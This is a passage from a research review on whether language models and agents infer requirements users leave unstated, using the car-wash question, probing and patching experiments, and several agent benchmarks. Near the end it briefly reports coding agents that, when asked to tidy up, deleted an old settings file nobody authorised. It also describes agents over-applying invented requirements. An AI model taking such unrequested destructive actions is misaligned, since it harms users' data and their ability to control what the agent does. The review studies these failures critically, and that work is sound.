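If the prompt can change each pattern's weight by at most a factor of *B*, the tempting pattern wins whenever it was more than *B*² times as common in training as its rival. With *B* = 3, for example, a pattern ten times as common as its rival wins under any prompt. On this account, a plainly worded constraint helps because it changes the weights more than a vague one.

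This fits the results on CORE-100, but Hu and colleagues could not measure the training frequencies or the weights. Their simpler main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weights. Under that assumption, stating a constraint could never help, so the theorem can't describe the models that improved on CORE-100.

### Looking for the constraint inside a model

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, by three of the CORE-100 researchers, looked for the constraint in the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. It used prompts from CORE100, the earlier set of scenarios taken from HOB.

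The researchers first trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that sort prompts into two groups using a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. They recorded the state at the last token of each prompt, trained one probe per layer to distinguish Active from Removed prompts, and tested the probes on scenarios not used in training. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27 of 40, and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20 of 24. The study concludes that both models represent whether the constraint applies.

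A probe could also succeed by detecting differences in wording. The earlier set seems to reuse HOB's loose rewrites, which change much more than the constraint. Testing on new scenarios keeps a probe from succeeding by memorising particular prompts, but the probe could still learn patterns the rewrites share, such as mentions of small objects.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B make this explanation more plausible. Its probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, close to its best. Detecting different words should take very few layers, while working out what an errand requires probably takes more. Qwen3-14B's probe reached 80% at layer 3 but kept improving until layer 27, so the later layers may add information about the constraint itself.

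The study doesn't report results for a classifier that sees only the words of the prompts, which would be a useful baseline. Probing CORE-100's closely matched pairs would be a stricter test, but a probe could still learn that couches and lamps belong to different groups.

The study also measured whether a stronger probe signal went with a stronger preference for the right answer. The correlation was 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B, below the threshold of 0.30 the researchers set in advance. They infer that the models represent the constraint but make little use of it. However, a probe that had learned only to recognise the wording of the rewrites could produce the same weak correlation.

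### Copying in a state from the explicit prompt

The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one prompt into another, as Yao and colleagues had done to trace chains of facts. At the layer where the probe had worked best, they replaced the Active prompt's state at the last token with the state from a prompt that stated the constraint. They measured the effect on

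*g* = log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(tempting answer).

In Qwen3-14B, the average *g* rose from 1.40 to 7.78. This increase of 6.4 nats (natural-log units) multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average *g* fell only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.42.

The copied state contained something that affects Qwen3-14B's answer, but it may not have been the constraint. With the explicit prompt, the model may already have computed the answer "drive" by layer 27, in which case the researchers copied that answer. The average also started above zero, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the copying corrected.

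On Removed prompts, *g* fell only from 1.66 to 0.82, so the model still favoured the right answer on average. This is harder to explain, because a state carrying either the constraint or the decision to drive should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The study treats the result as a sign that the repair is selective. The remaining layers may still be able to use the rest of the prompt to correct for a state that doesn't fit it. Copying in a state from an unrelated scenario would help to show what the state contributes.

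For GPT-OSS-20B, the study concludes that the constraint is present but that the model doesn't use it when choosing an answer. Yet its accuracy rose from 77% to 94% when the prompt stated the constraint, so it can use a constraint it reads. The copied state may not have contained the relevant information, or layer 20 may have been too late to make a difference. The researchers acknowledge that changing several layers at once might work where changing one did not.

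### Asking models to find the constraint themselves

Users can write the hidden constraint into a question only if they already know what the model might miss. A general instruction would be more useful because it doesn't require this knowledge.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, describing the user's car raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from zero to six out of 20. Jo also tried general instructions. Telling the model to act as an expert adviser produced no right answers. Jo then added a format from job-interview coaching, which required the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, and the model gave 17 right answers. With the description of the car as well, the score was 19, and with background about the trip it was 20. These last two additions gained only three right answers, which could be chance.

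Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. The model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, the rest of its answer can build on that. The model may also have been likely to recommend driving already, and described the task accordingly.

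Jo also challenged wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. When the original prompt was the bare question, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. It evidently had the relevant knowledge, although the challenge nearly states the answer. The study used only one question and had no Removed version, so the format may have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

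Li and colleagues told models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering HOB questions. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. A question counts as correct only if all ten of the model's answers are right, which can make a modest improvement look larger. For example, raising accuracy on each try from 95% to 98% raises the chance of ten right answers from 60% to 82%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual answers rose by about six points.

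A prompt can also raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on one kind of question. Under the strict measure, Llama 4 Scout improved by 6.6 points overall, but its score fell by 9.9 points on questions where the constraint applied and rose by 29.8 on those where it didn't, because the prompt had made it less cautious. GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points on both kinds of question, which looks more like a real repair.

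That improvement did not carry over to CORE-100. Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons there, testing three instructions on each of four models. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List necessary conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
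| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −1.9 | −5.6 |

Even if none of the instructions had any effect, twelve independent comparisons would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Li and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant, with its p-value rising from 0.0032 to 0.038. The next smallest corrected p-value was 0.11, for GPT-OSS-120B's loss from the same instruction. GPT-5.4's loss from listing conditions, the instruction that had seemed to help it on HOB, had a corrected p-value of 0.18.

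On Active versions, stating the constraint raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.4 points, but asking the model to list the necessary conditions raised it by only 0.4. For GPT-OSS-120B, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 11.0 points, while asking for the conditions lowered it by 3.1. Only DeepSeek R1 gained nearly as much from listing conditions (2.6 points) as from being told the constraint (3.6).

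This is evidence that these models need more than a general nudge. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B seem to have trouble identifying the constraint even when asked to look for it, which supports Geva and colleagues' view that finding the missing step is a separate ability. Alternatively, the models may list the constraint and then ignore it. Checking how often the constraint appears in their lists would help distinguish these explanations.

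Some of the four models tested had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, already scored 100% on Active versions. The experiment left out Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, which had more room to improve, and used only one wording of each instruction.

### Two conflicting results on prompting

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* tested similar instructions on ten models and reported that every one of them greatly increased over-applying. The table compares its results with CORE-100's for the four models both studies tested. It shows the fall in accuracy on Removed versions in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

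| Model | Step by step, earlier set | Step by step, CORE-100 | Listing conditions, earlier set | Listing conditions, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. CORE-100 can also detect this kind of harm. In a further test, when Li and colleagues told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1's rate of over-applying constraints rose by 31 points.

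Differences between the scenarios don't seem to explain the conflict either, because the earlier set's results also disagree with those from HOB, the benchmark its scenarios came from. With the instruction to list conditions, GPT-5.4 answered 100 of HOB's 141 constraint-removed questions (70.9%) correctly all ten times. It made at least one error on each of the other 41, so any selection of 100 questions from the 141 would include at least 59 that it always got right. But with the same kind of instruction, its accuracy on the earlier set's Removed versions was about 35%. The figures for Llama 4 Scout and Gemini conflict in the same way. If the questions were the same, something else must have changed, such as the exact instruction, the version of the model, or the grading.

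The study's results on longer thinking suggest a problem with the grading. The researchers varied the *thinking budget*, a limit on how much reasoning a model may write before answering, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. They report that turning on thinking made four models over-apply constraints far more often. But DeepSeek R1 always writes out its reasoning and has no such setting, so they recorded the requested budget without being able to apply it. R1's accuracy on Active versions stayed about the same, at 83% to 86% compared with 85% in the original test. Its accuracy on Removed versions fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%, which the budget can't have caused.

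The study also lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Removed versions at the largest budget, which must be an error because accuracy cannot be negative.

Qwen3-32B graded the answers in both HOB and the earlier set. On HOB, its grading prompt included the question, the goal, the right answer, the tempting answer and a description of the constraint, or a note that there was none for Removed versions. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* reports using HOB's grading prompt but doesn't print it, so it is unclear what information the grader had in the tests of instructions and thinking.

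In an audit by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 graded 120 answers to Removed versions of CORE-100 scenarios. A program had already determined which option each answer chose, and 96 of the answers were correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 120 when it received no information about the constraint, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong when it received the constraint from the Active version.

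The same error would produce the earlier set's pattern of steady accuracy on Active versions and a collapse on Removed ones. It probably didn't affect the original tests without special instructions, whose scores on Removed versions closely match HOB's. The error is the most likely explanation for the conflict, but confirming it would require regrading the saved answers. Until then, CORE-100 is the better guide, because a program scored its answers.

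The study's explanation of how the instructions cause harm is also weak. Its evidence that they work by making models mention the constraint is that at least 91% of correct answers mentioned it. But 84% to 96% of all answers counted as mentioning it, so a high share among the correct ones is unsurprising. An answer counted if it shared two content words with a description of the constraint, and words such as "car" and "wash" could come from the question.

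### Longer thinking

CORE-100 has no results for different thinking budgets. Tang's results on BrainBench suggest a small benefit, since extended thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points each.

Hu and colleagues found much larger benefits in some models on a different task. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might describe someone who could be either Albert Einstein or the physicist Edward Witten, then say that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers asked in separate conversations whether each candidate had won it, so that they could identify errors on questions where the model could supply both facts. The table shows error rates in per cent at two levels of thinking. For DeepSeek, it compares a chat model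 with a reasoning model.

| Model | All questions, less thinking | All questions, more thinking | Both facts known, less thinking | Both facts known, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With less thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed to use facts it could state when asked directly, but more thinking corrected most of those failures. DeepSeek improved by a similar proportion, while GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini got slightly worse. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

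Models may have guessed some of the "known" facts correctly. The separate questions had yes/no answers, so a model guessing on both would get both right a quarter of the time. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain why Claude's errors on these questions fell from 19% to under 3%.

The scientist questions provide a rough check on the theory that common patterns from training cause the errors. All eight combinations made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous, the opposite of what would happen if models simply favoured the more famous name. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading patterns are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award.

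These results show that longer thinking can help a model use what it knows, at least when the question names the deciding fact. The Einstein question mentions the prize, so the model only has to recall who won it. An implicit question also requires the model to think of the relevant fact, and longer thinking may help less if it never does.

### Requiring a clarifying question

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on requests with an unmentioned problem, such as an instruction involving an object that isn't in the picture. The models often went along with the request even when they could identify the problem if asked about it directly. Requiring them to ask a clarifying question raised accuracy above 94%.

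This supports the idea that models can detect more than their usual answers suggest. But the requirement is a strong hint, because it implies that something in the request needs clearing up. The test focused on requests that had a problem, so the high score doesn't show how often the same rule would lead to pointless questions about sound requests. For example, asking where the car is would be useful before a car wash, but not before a trip to buy a gift card.

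## Whether agents act on requirements that users leave unsaid

If a model advises a user to walk to the car wash, the user can ignore the advice and drive. But an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may act before its user notices a mistake. People disagree about whether short trick questions reveal anything about this risk. Danilevsky doubts that tricking a model shows much. Also, unlike a model that only answers a question, an agent can look at a calendar, check its own work or ask the user.

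In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) argue that everyday requests routinely leave out requirements that the user expects the listener to infer. One of their examples is "Delete old documents to free up space." Deleting the largest old files would free up space fastest, but the user presumably wants to keep active projects and anything without a backup. As in the car-wash question, an unstated condition can rule out the obvious answer.

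An agent can infer from common knowledge that people don't want to lose their only copy of a file, so ignoring that requirement may be a failure of inference. But it has no way to infer that a particular user wants a backup meal in every meal plan. If it leaves one out, it has failed to ask or remember, which the car-wash question doesn't test.

### Requirements that an agent can work out

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter define implicit intelligence as an agent's ability to notice, think through and meet "requirements that users expect but never explicitly state". Their 205 scenarios fall into four categories:

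- implicit reasoning (70 scenarios), such as silencing a phone during a medical appointment but letting emergency contacts through
- catastrophic risk (56), such as deleting old documents without destroying irreplaceable work
- privacy and security (46), such as removing internal comments about pricing before forwarding an email thread to a vendor
- accessibility (33), such as using larger text when setting up video calls for someone with impaired vision

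Each scenario takes place on a simulated iPhone. A text file lists the apps and settings, what each action does, and some hidden rules. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by reading this file, returning the result of each action, and tracking what has changed. The agent sees the request and the available actions, but must use actions to find out the current settings. It can take up to 50 actions and can't ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the final state of the phone against typically three to five pass/fail criteria.

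In one scenario, a podcast is playing through the user's AirPods, and the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen with one earbud each. Stereo sends a different channel to each ear, so each listener would hear only one channel. The phone's balance is also set well to the right, which would make one earbud much louder. The agent must turn on mono audio, which sends the full sound to both earbuds, and centre the balance. A hidden rule pauses the podcast when mono audio changes, so the agent also has to restart it.

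GPT-5 passed in eight steps. It listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was connected, and switched to the AirPods. It then read the audio settings, turned on mono audio, centred the balance and pressed play.

An agent that only connected the AirPods would have met two of the four criteria and missed the other two, because the podcast would have kept playing. Agents can therefore meet some criteria just by following the literal request, so the pass rate, which requires them to meet every criterion, better measures whether they handled what the user left out. The table shows the pass rate and the share of criteria met, in per cent, for eight of the 16 models.

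| Model | Pass rate | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 37.8 |

These rates don't measure how often agents fail ordinary requests. A model drafted the scenarios and made them harder when a leading model passed. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one met every criterion, which removed both impossible scenarios and easy ones. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

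Many failures occurred because agents didn't check the current settings or other relevant information. In the AirPods scenario, agents turned on mono audio in 89% of attempts across 11 models, but also centred the balance in only 11%. Most models could evidently infer what sharing earbuds requires, but they missed a problem they could have found by reading the settings. In another scenario, the user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the phone even though the audio was playing through an Apple TV. When agents archived old documents, 68% skipped a check that would have shown that some of the documents were awaiting legal review.

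An agent's failure to look something up is only partly comparable to a failure on the car-wash question, which gives a model nothing to look up. But an agent has to realise that a setting might matter before it has a reason to check it, which is close to what Geva and colleagues mean by finding the missing step. Some scenarios instead test specialist knowledge. One requires knowing that the iPhone's live captions don't support Swahili, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede may have little to do with inference.

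### Requirements that agents leave to the user

Agents that can talk to their users can also ask about requirements left unsaid. *π-BENCH* (2026) contains 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, which can draw on files and conversations from earlier sessions. The tasks contain 524 *hidden intents*, which are requirements missing from the opening request.

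The agent may satisfy a hidden intent unprompted, ask a specific question about it, or do neither, in which case the user eventually states it. Confusingly, the study uses the label "inferred" for intents that the agent asked about. The proactivity score gives equal credit for satisfying an intent and for asking about it. A separate completeness score measures how much of the finished work meets a checklist.

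Across nine models, agents satisfied an average of 53% of hidden intents unprompted and asked about 10%, leaving the user to state the other 37%. They asked about just over a fifth of the intents they hadn't already satisfied. Qwen3.6 Plus left the smallest share to the user, at 26%.

*π-BENCH* describes a common failure in which agents complete the visible request but leave the unstated requirements to the user. The gap between completeness and proactivity scores was widest when agents prepared legal work for someone else to take over. They averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity, because they drafted the requested document without checking for missing materials or unresolved problems. Completeness was high partly because, before the session ended, the user had supplied whatever the agents missed.

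Only some of these failures concern inference. A colleague could guess that a legal handover should mention missing documents. But in another task, a researcher requests a week of meals within a budget and, without saying so, also wants a table, nutritional totals for each meal and backup options. Earlier sessions contain some of these preferences, so an agent can succeed by remembering them. Removing the earlier sessions from linked tasks lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points across the three models tested, but completeness by only 2.5.

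### What happens when agents have to ask

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of asking questions by keeping the request the same and changing only what the user discloses. An agent must recommend a book from a catalogue of 20,000. In one task, the user wants science fiction for young adults, published no later than 2001. The simulated user follows fixed rules and behaves in one of three ways. The table shows four agents' average success rate when a suitable book existed.

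| What the user discloses | One trial | All four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement at the start | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| One at the start, the rest when asked | 0.756 | 0.582 |
| At least one requirement never stated | 0.283 | 0.099 |

If all the tasks in the last row were equally hard, an agent that succeeds 28.3% of the time would succeed four times in a row only 0.6% of the time. The actual figure was 9.9%, which means that agents consistently solved a few tasks and failed many others.

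In the middle condition, agents could learn every requirement by asking one broad question, and they failed mainly because they didn't ask it. GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly every task when the user volunteered the requirements, but only 42% to 46% when it had to ask for them, depending on the search tool. It succeeded in all 101 trials in which it learned every requirement. When a sentence told agents that the user might have unstated requirements and that they should ask about them first, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by 59 points, and every agent succeeded in at least 93% of trials.

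General instructions to look for constraints mostly failed on CORE-100, where models had to find the answer themselves. Here the user has the answer and readily gives it, so the agents needed only a reminder to ask. The middle condition therefore measures whether an agent asks by default, and is a poor measure of whether it can infer the requirement.

In the hardest condition, the user answers a question about a withheld requirement with "I'd rather not say". The agent can still propose a book, which the user accepts or rejects without giving a reason. In the science-fiction task, the DeepSeek agent proposed *I, Robot*, and the user rejected it. The agent then made *Fahrenheit 451* its final recommendation without proposing it first, and failed because the catalogue doesn't class it as a young adult book. In 78% of failures in this condition, the agent recommended a book it had never proposed.

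A simple program that uses no language model did much better, solving 43 of the 45 tasks in this condition that had a suitable book and that all the agents attempted. It works by elimination:

1. Ask about every field, such as genre and country, and discard books that don't fit the answers.
2. For each field that the user declines to discuss, list the requirements that the user might be withholding.
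3. Propose the book that satisfies the most possibilities on the list.
4. If the user rejects it, cross off every possibility that the book satisfied, then propose another.
5. Recommend the book that the user accepts, or no book if nothing fits.

Suppose a user asks for science fiction but withholds a second genre that the book must also fit, and the program has to infer it. If the user rejects a science-fiction book that is also classed as horror and satire, the program can rule out both as the missing genre. A book that fits many genres is more likely to be right, and it rules out more genres if it is wrong. The program needed a median of three proposals for each success.

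The comparison was partly unfair, because the program was built to treat a refusal to answer as a sign of a hidden requirement and a rejection as proof that the book fails at least one requirement. The agents' instructions didn't explain either point. When Narasimhan and Narasimhan explained both and told agents to propose a book before recommending it, the agents solved 71% to 83% of a smaller set of tasks, while the program solved all of them. The remaining gap seems to exist because the agents didn't keep track of the possibilities and eliminate them systematically.

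This is a kind of inference, but it requires more guessing than the car-wash question, since nothing about science fiction suggests that a reader wants a young adult book. Real users also seldom refuse to explain what they want. Narasimhan and Narasimhan cite a collection of 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. The person looking for a film stated 36% of initial requirements about genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion. The middle condition is therefore closer to ordinary conversation, at least about films.

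### What agents ask about

An agent can ask questions often and still miss requirements the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as planning a trip or sending a job offer. A language model simulated 44 users, rewrote the task instructions in each user's words, and answered the agent's questions. The rewritten requests could omit requirements or add new ones. Agents completed an average of 69% of the original tasks but only 44% of the rewritten ones.

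When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of its attempts at rewritten requests, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and the other seven models in fewer than 5%. Agents asked more often when they had to take an action, such as booking or sending something. GPT-6 Astra then asked in 53.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%.

Only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Asking about a stated requirement can be useful, since a user may want to confirm a price before the agent sends an offer, but it doesn't help the agent discover what the user left out.

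When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. A similar rule had worked well in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Part of the reason it didn't help here was the simulated users' answers. In the main experiment, 78% of these answers added details that weren't in the original task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, agents asked which year the user meant and were told 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

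Of the 1,230 attempts that scored lower than the same model had on the original request, 59.9% failed mainly because the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. These figures support the view that carrying out the steps is harder than finding them, at least in long web tasks. They are approximate because, after correcting for chance agreement, human annotators often disagreed with the automatic judge about whether a user had raised a requirement.

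Asking has a cost, so the best agent wouldn't ask about everything. Suppose an agent's guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L*, and a question costs *c*. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

An agent that is 95% sure of its guess should ask a question that takes a minute of the user's time only if a wrong guess would waste more than 20 minutes. If only one question in four uncovers the missing requirement, the threshold rises to 80 minutes. Under either threshold, the agent should ask before deleting the only copy of a document but not before choosing a podcast's volume.

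*AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents on incomplete instructions, also found that agents seldom asked about unclear constraints, and estimated that asking did little to improve compliance. It therefore recommends that users state which data an agent may use, what it may do, and which changes need approval, rather than rely on it to infer these limits from the goal.

### Whether the tests penalise inventing a requirement

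Models often over-apply constraints on CORE-100, and an agent could similarly act on a requirement that the user doesn't have. The four main agent tests mostly miss this mistake. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter penalise some unwanted actions, such as deleting a favourite file, but they don't pair their scenarios with versions without the unstated requirement. An agent that turned on mono audio and centred the balance whenever it connected headphones would pass the AirPods scenario, but it could annoy a user who had set the balance to suit their hearing.

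*π-BENCH* does not lower an agent's proactivity score for unwanted additions, so an agent can benefit from including every table and backup option that a user might want. The paper acknowledges that an agent that infers too much may go beyond what the user intended. In τ-Rec-Books, an invented requirement does no harm unless it leads the agent to reject every suitable book. PersonaCUABench can penalise agents for following requirements that the simulated user invents. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on original requests that involved taking an action fell from 58.3% to 47.2% when it had to ask a question about them.

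Other tests focus on unrequested actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives coding agents harmless tasks that they can complete without exceeding their instructions, and records whether they do anything the user didn't authorise. In one example, when asked to tidy up, three of four agents deleted an old settings file. The grading guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separates unrequested changes that a task needs from those that only expand it, and has graders record whether the agent told the user about the changes.

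An agent that did only what the user literally said would do well on tests of overeagerness and badly on tests of unstated requirements, while one that added every plausible precaution could do the reverse. Subtracting scores from separate tests with different tasks wouldn't show how well an agent distinguishes needed steps from unneeded ones, so researchers would need to measure both kinds of mistake on matched tasks.

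### Linking the questions to agents

Some models have scores on both CORE-100 and one of the agent tests, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the percentages for selectivity on CORE-100, the pass rate from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, and proactivity on *π-BENCH*.

| Model | Selectivity | Pass rate | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3 | 22.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.6 | – | 57.1 |
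| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | – | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5 | – | 43.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4 | 28.3 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 16.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | – | 67.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.0 | 11.2 | – |

The two models with higher selectivity than GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout also had higher pass rates, but they may just be better overall. Proactivity doesn't follow selectivity. GPT-5.4 had the lowest selectivity and the highest proactivity of the four models in its comparison. This is unsurprising if proactivity depends largely on remembering preferences and adding useful extras, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

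A better experiment would turn the CORE-100 scenarios into tasks for agents. For the car wash, an agent could book a slot and set up directions, choosing between a walking route and a driving route. In the Removed version, the user would be collecting a gift card. The agent's selectivity would be

*S* = *p*(driving route | wash) − *p*(driving route | gift card).

A third version would state that the car has to be there. If an agent still chose the wrong route, its problem would be in carrying out the task rather than in inferring the requirement. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, provides a model for this comparison. It removes one kind of detail from a complete query and scores the answers to both versions against the complete query, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the omission.

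The same models would also answer the original questions. Comparing average scores across ten models would reveal little, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Comparing individual scenarios would be more informative. If short questions predict what agents do, a model should choose the wrong route mainly in scenarios where it also gave the wrong answer, and it should over-apply constraints in the same scenarios where its answers did. Some runs could let the agent ask the user questions, with a small penalty for each. People would need to rate the new tasks first, because turning a question into a task might change what people expect.
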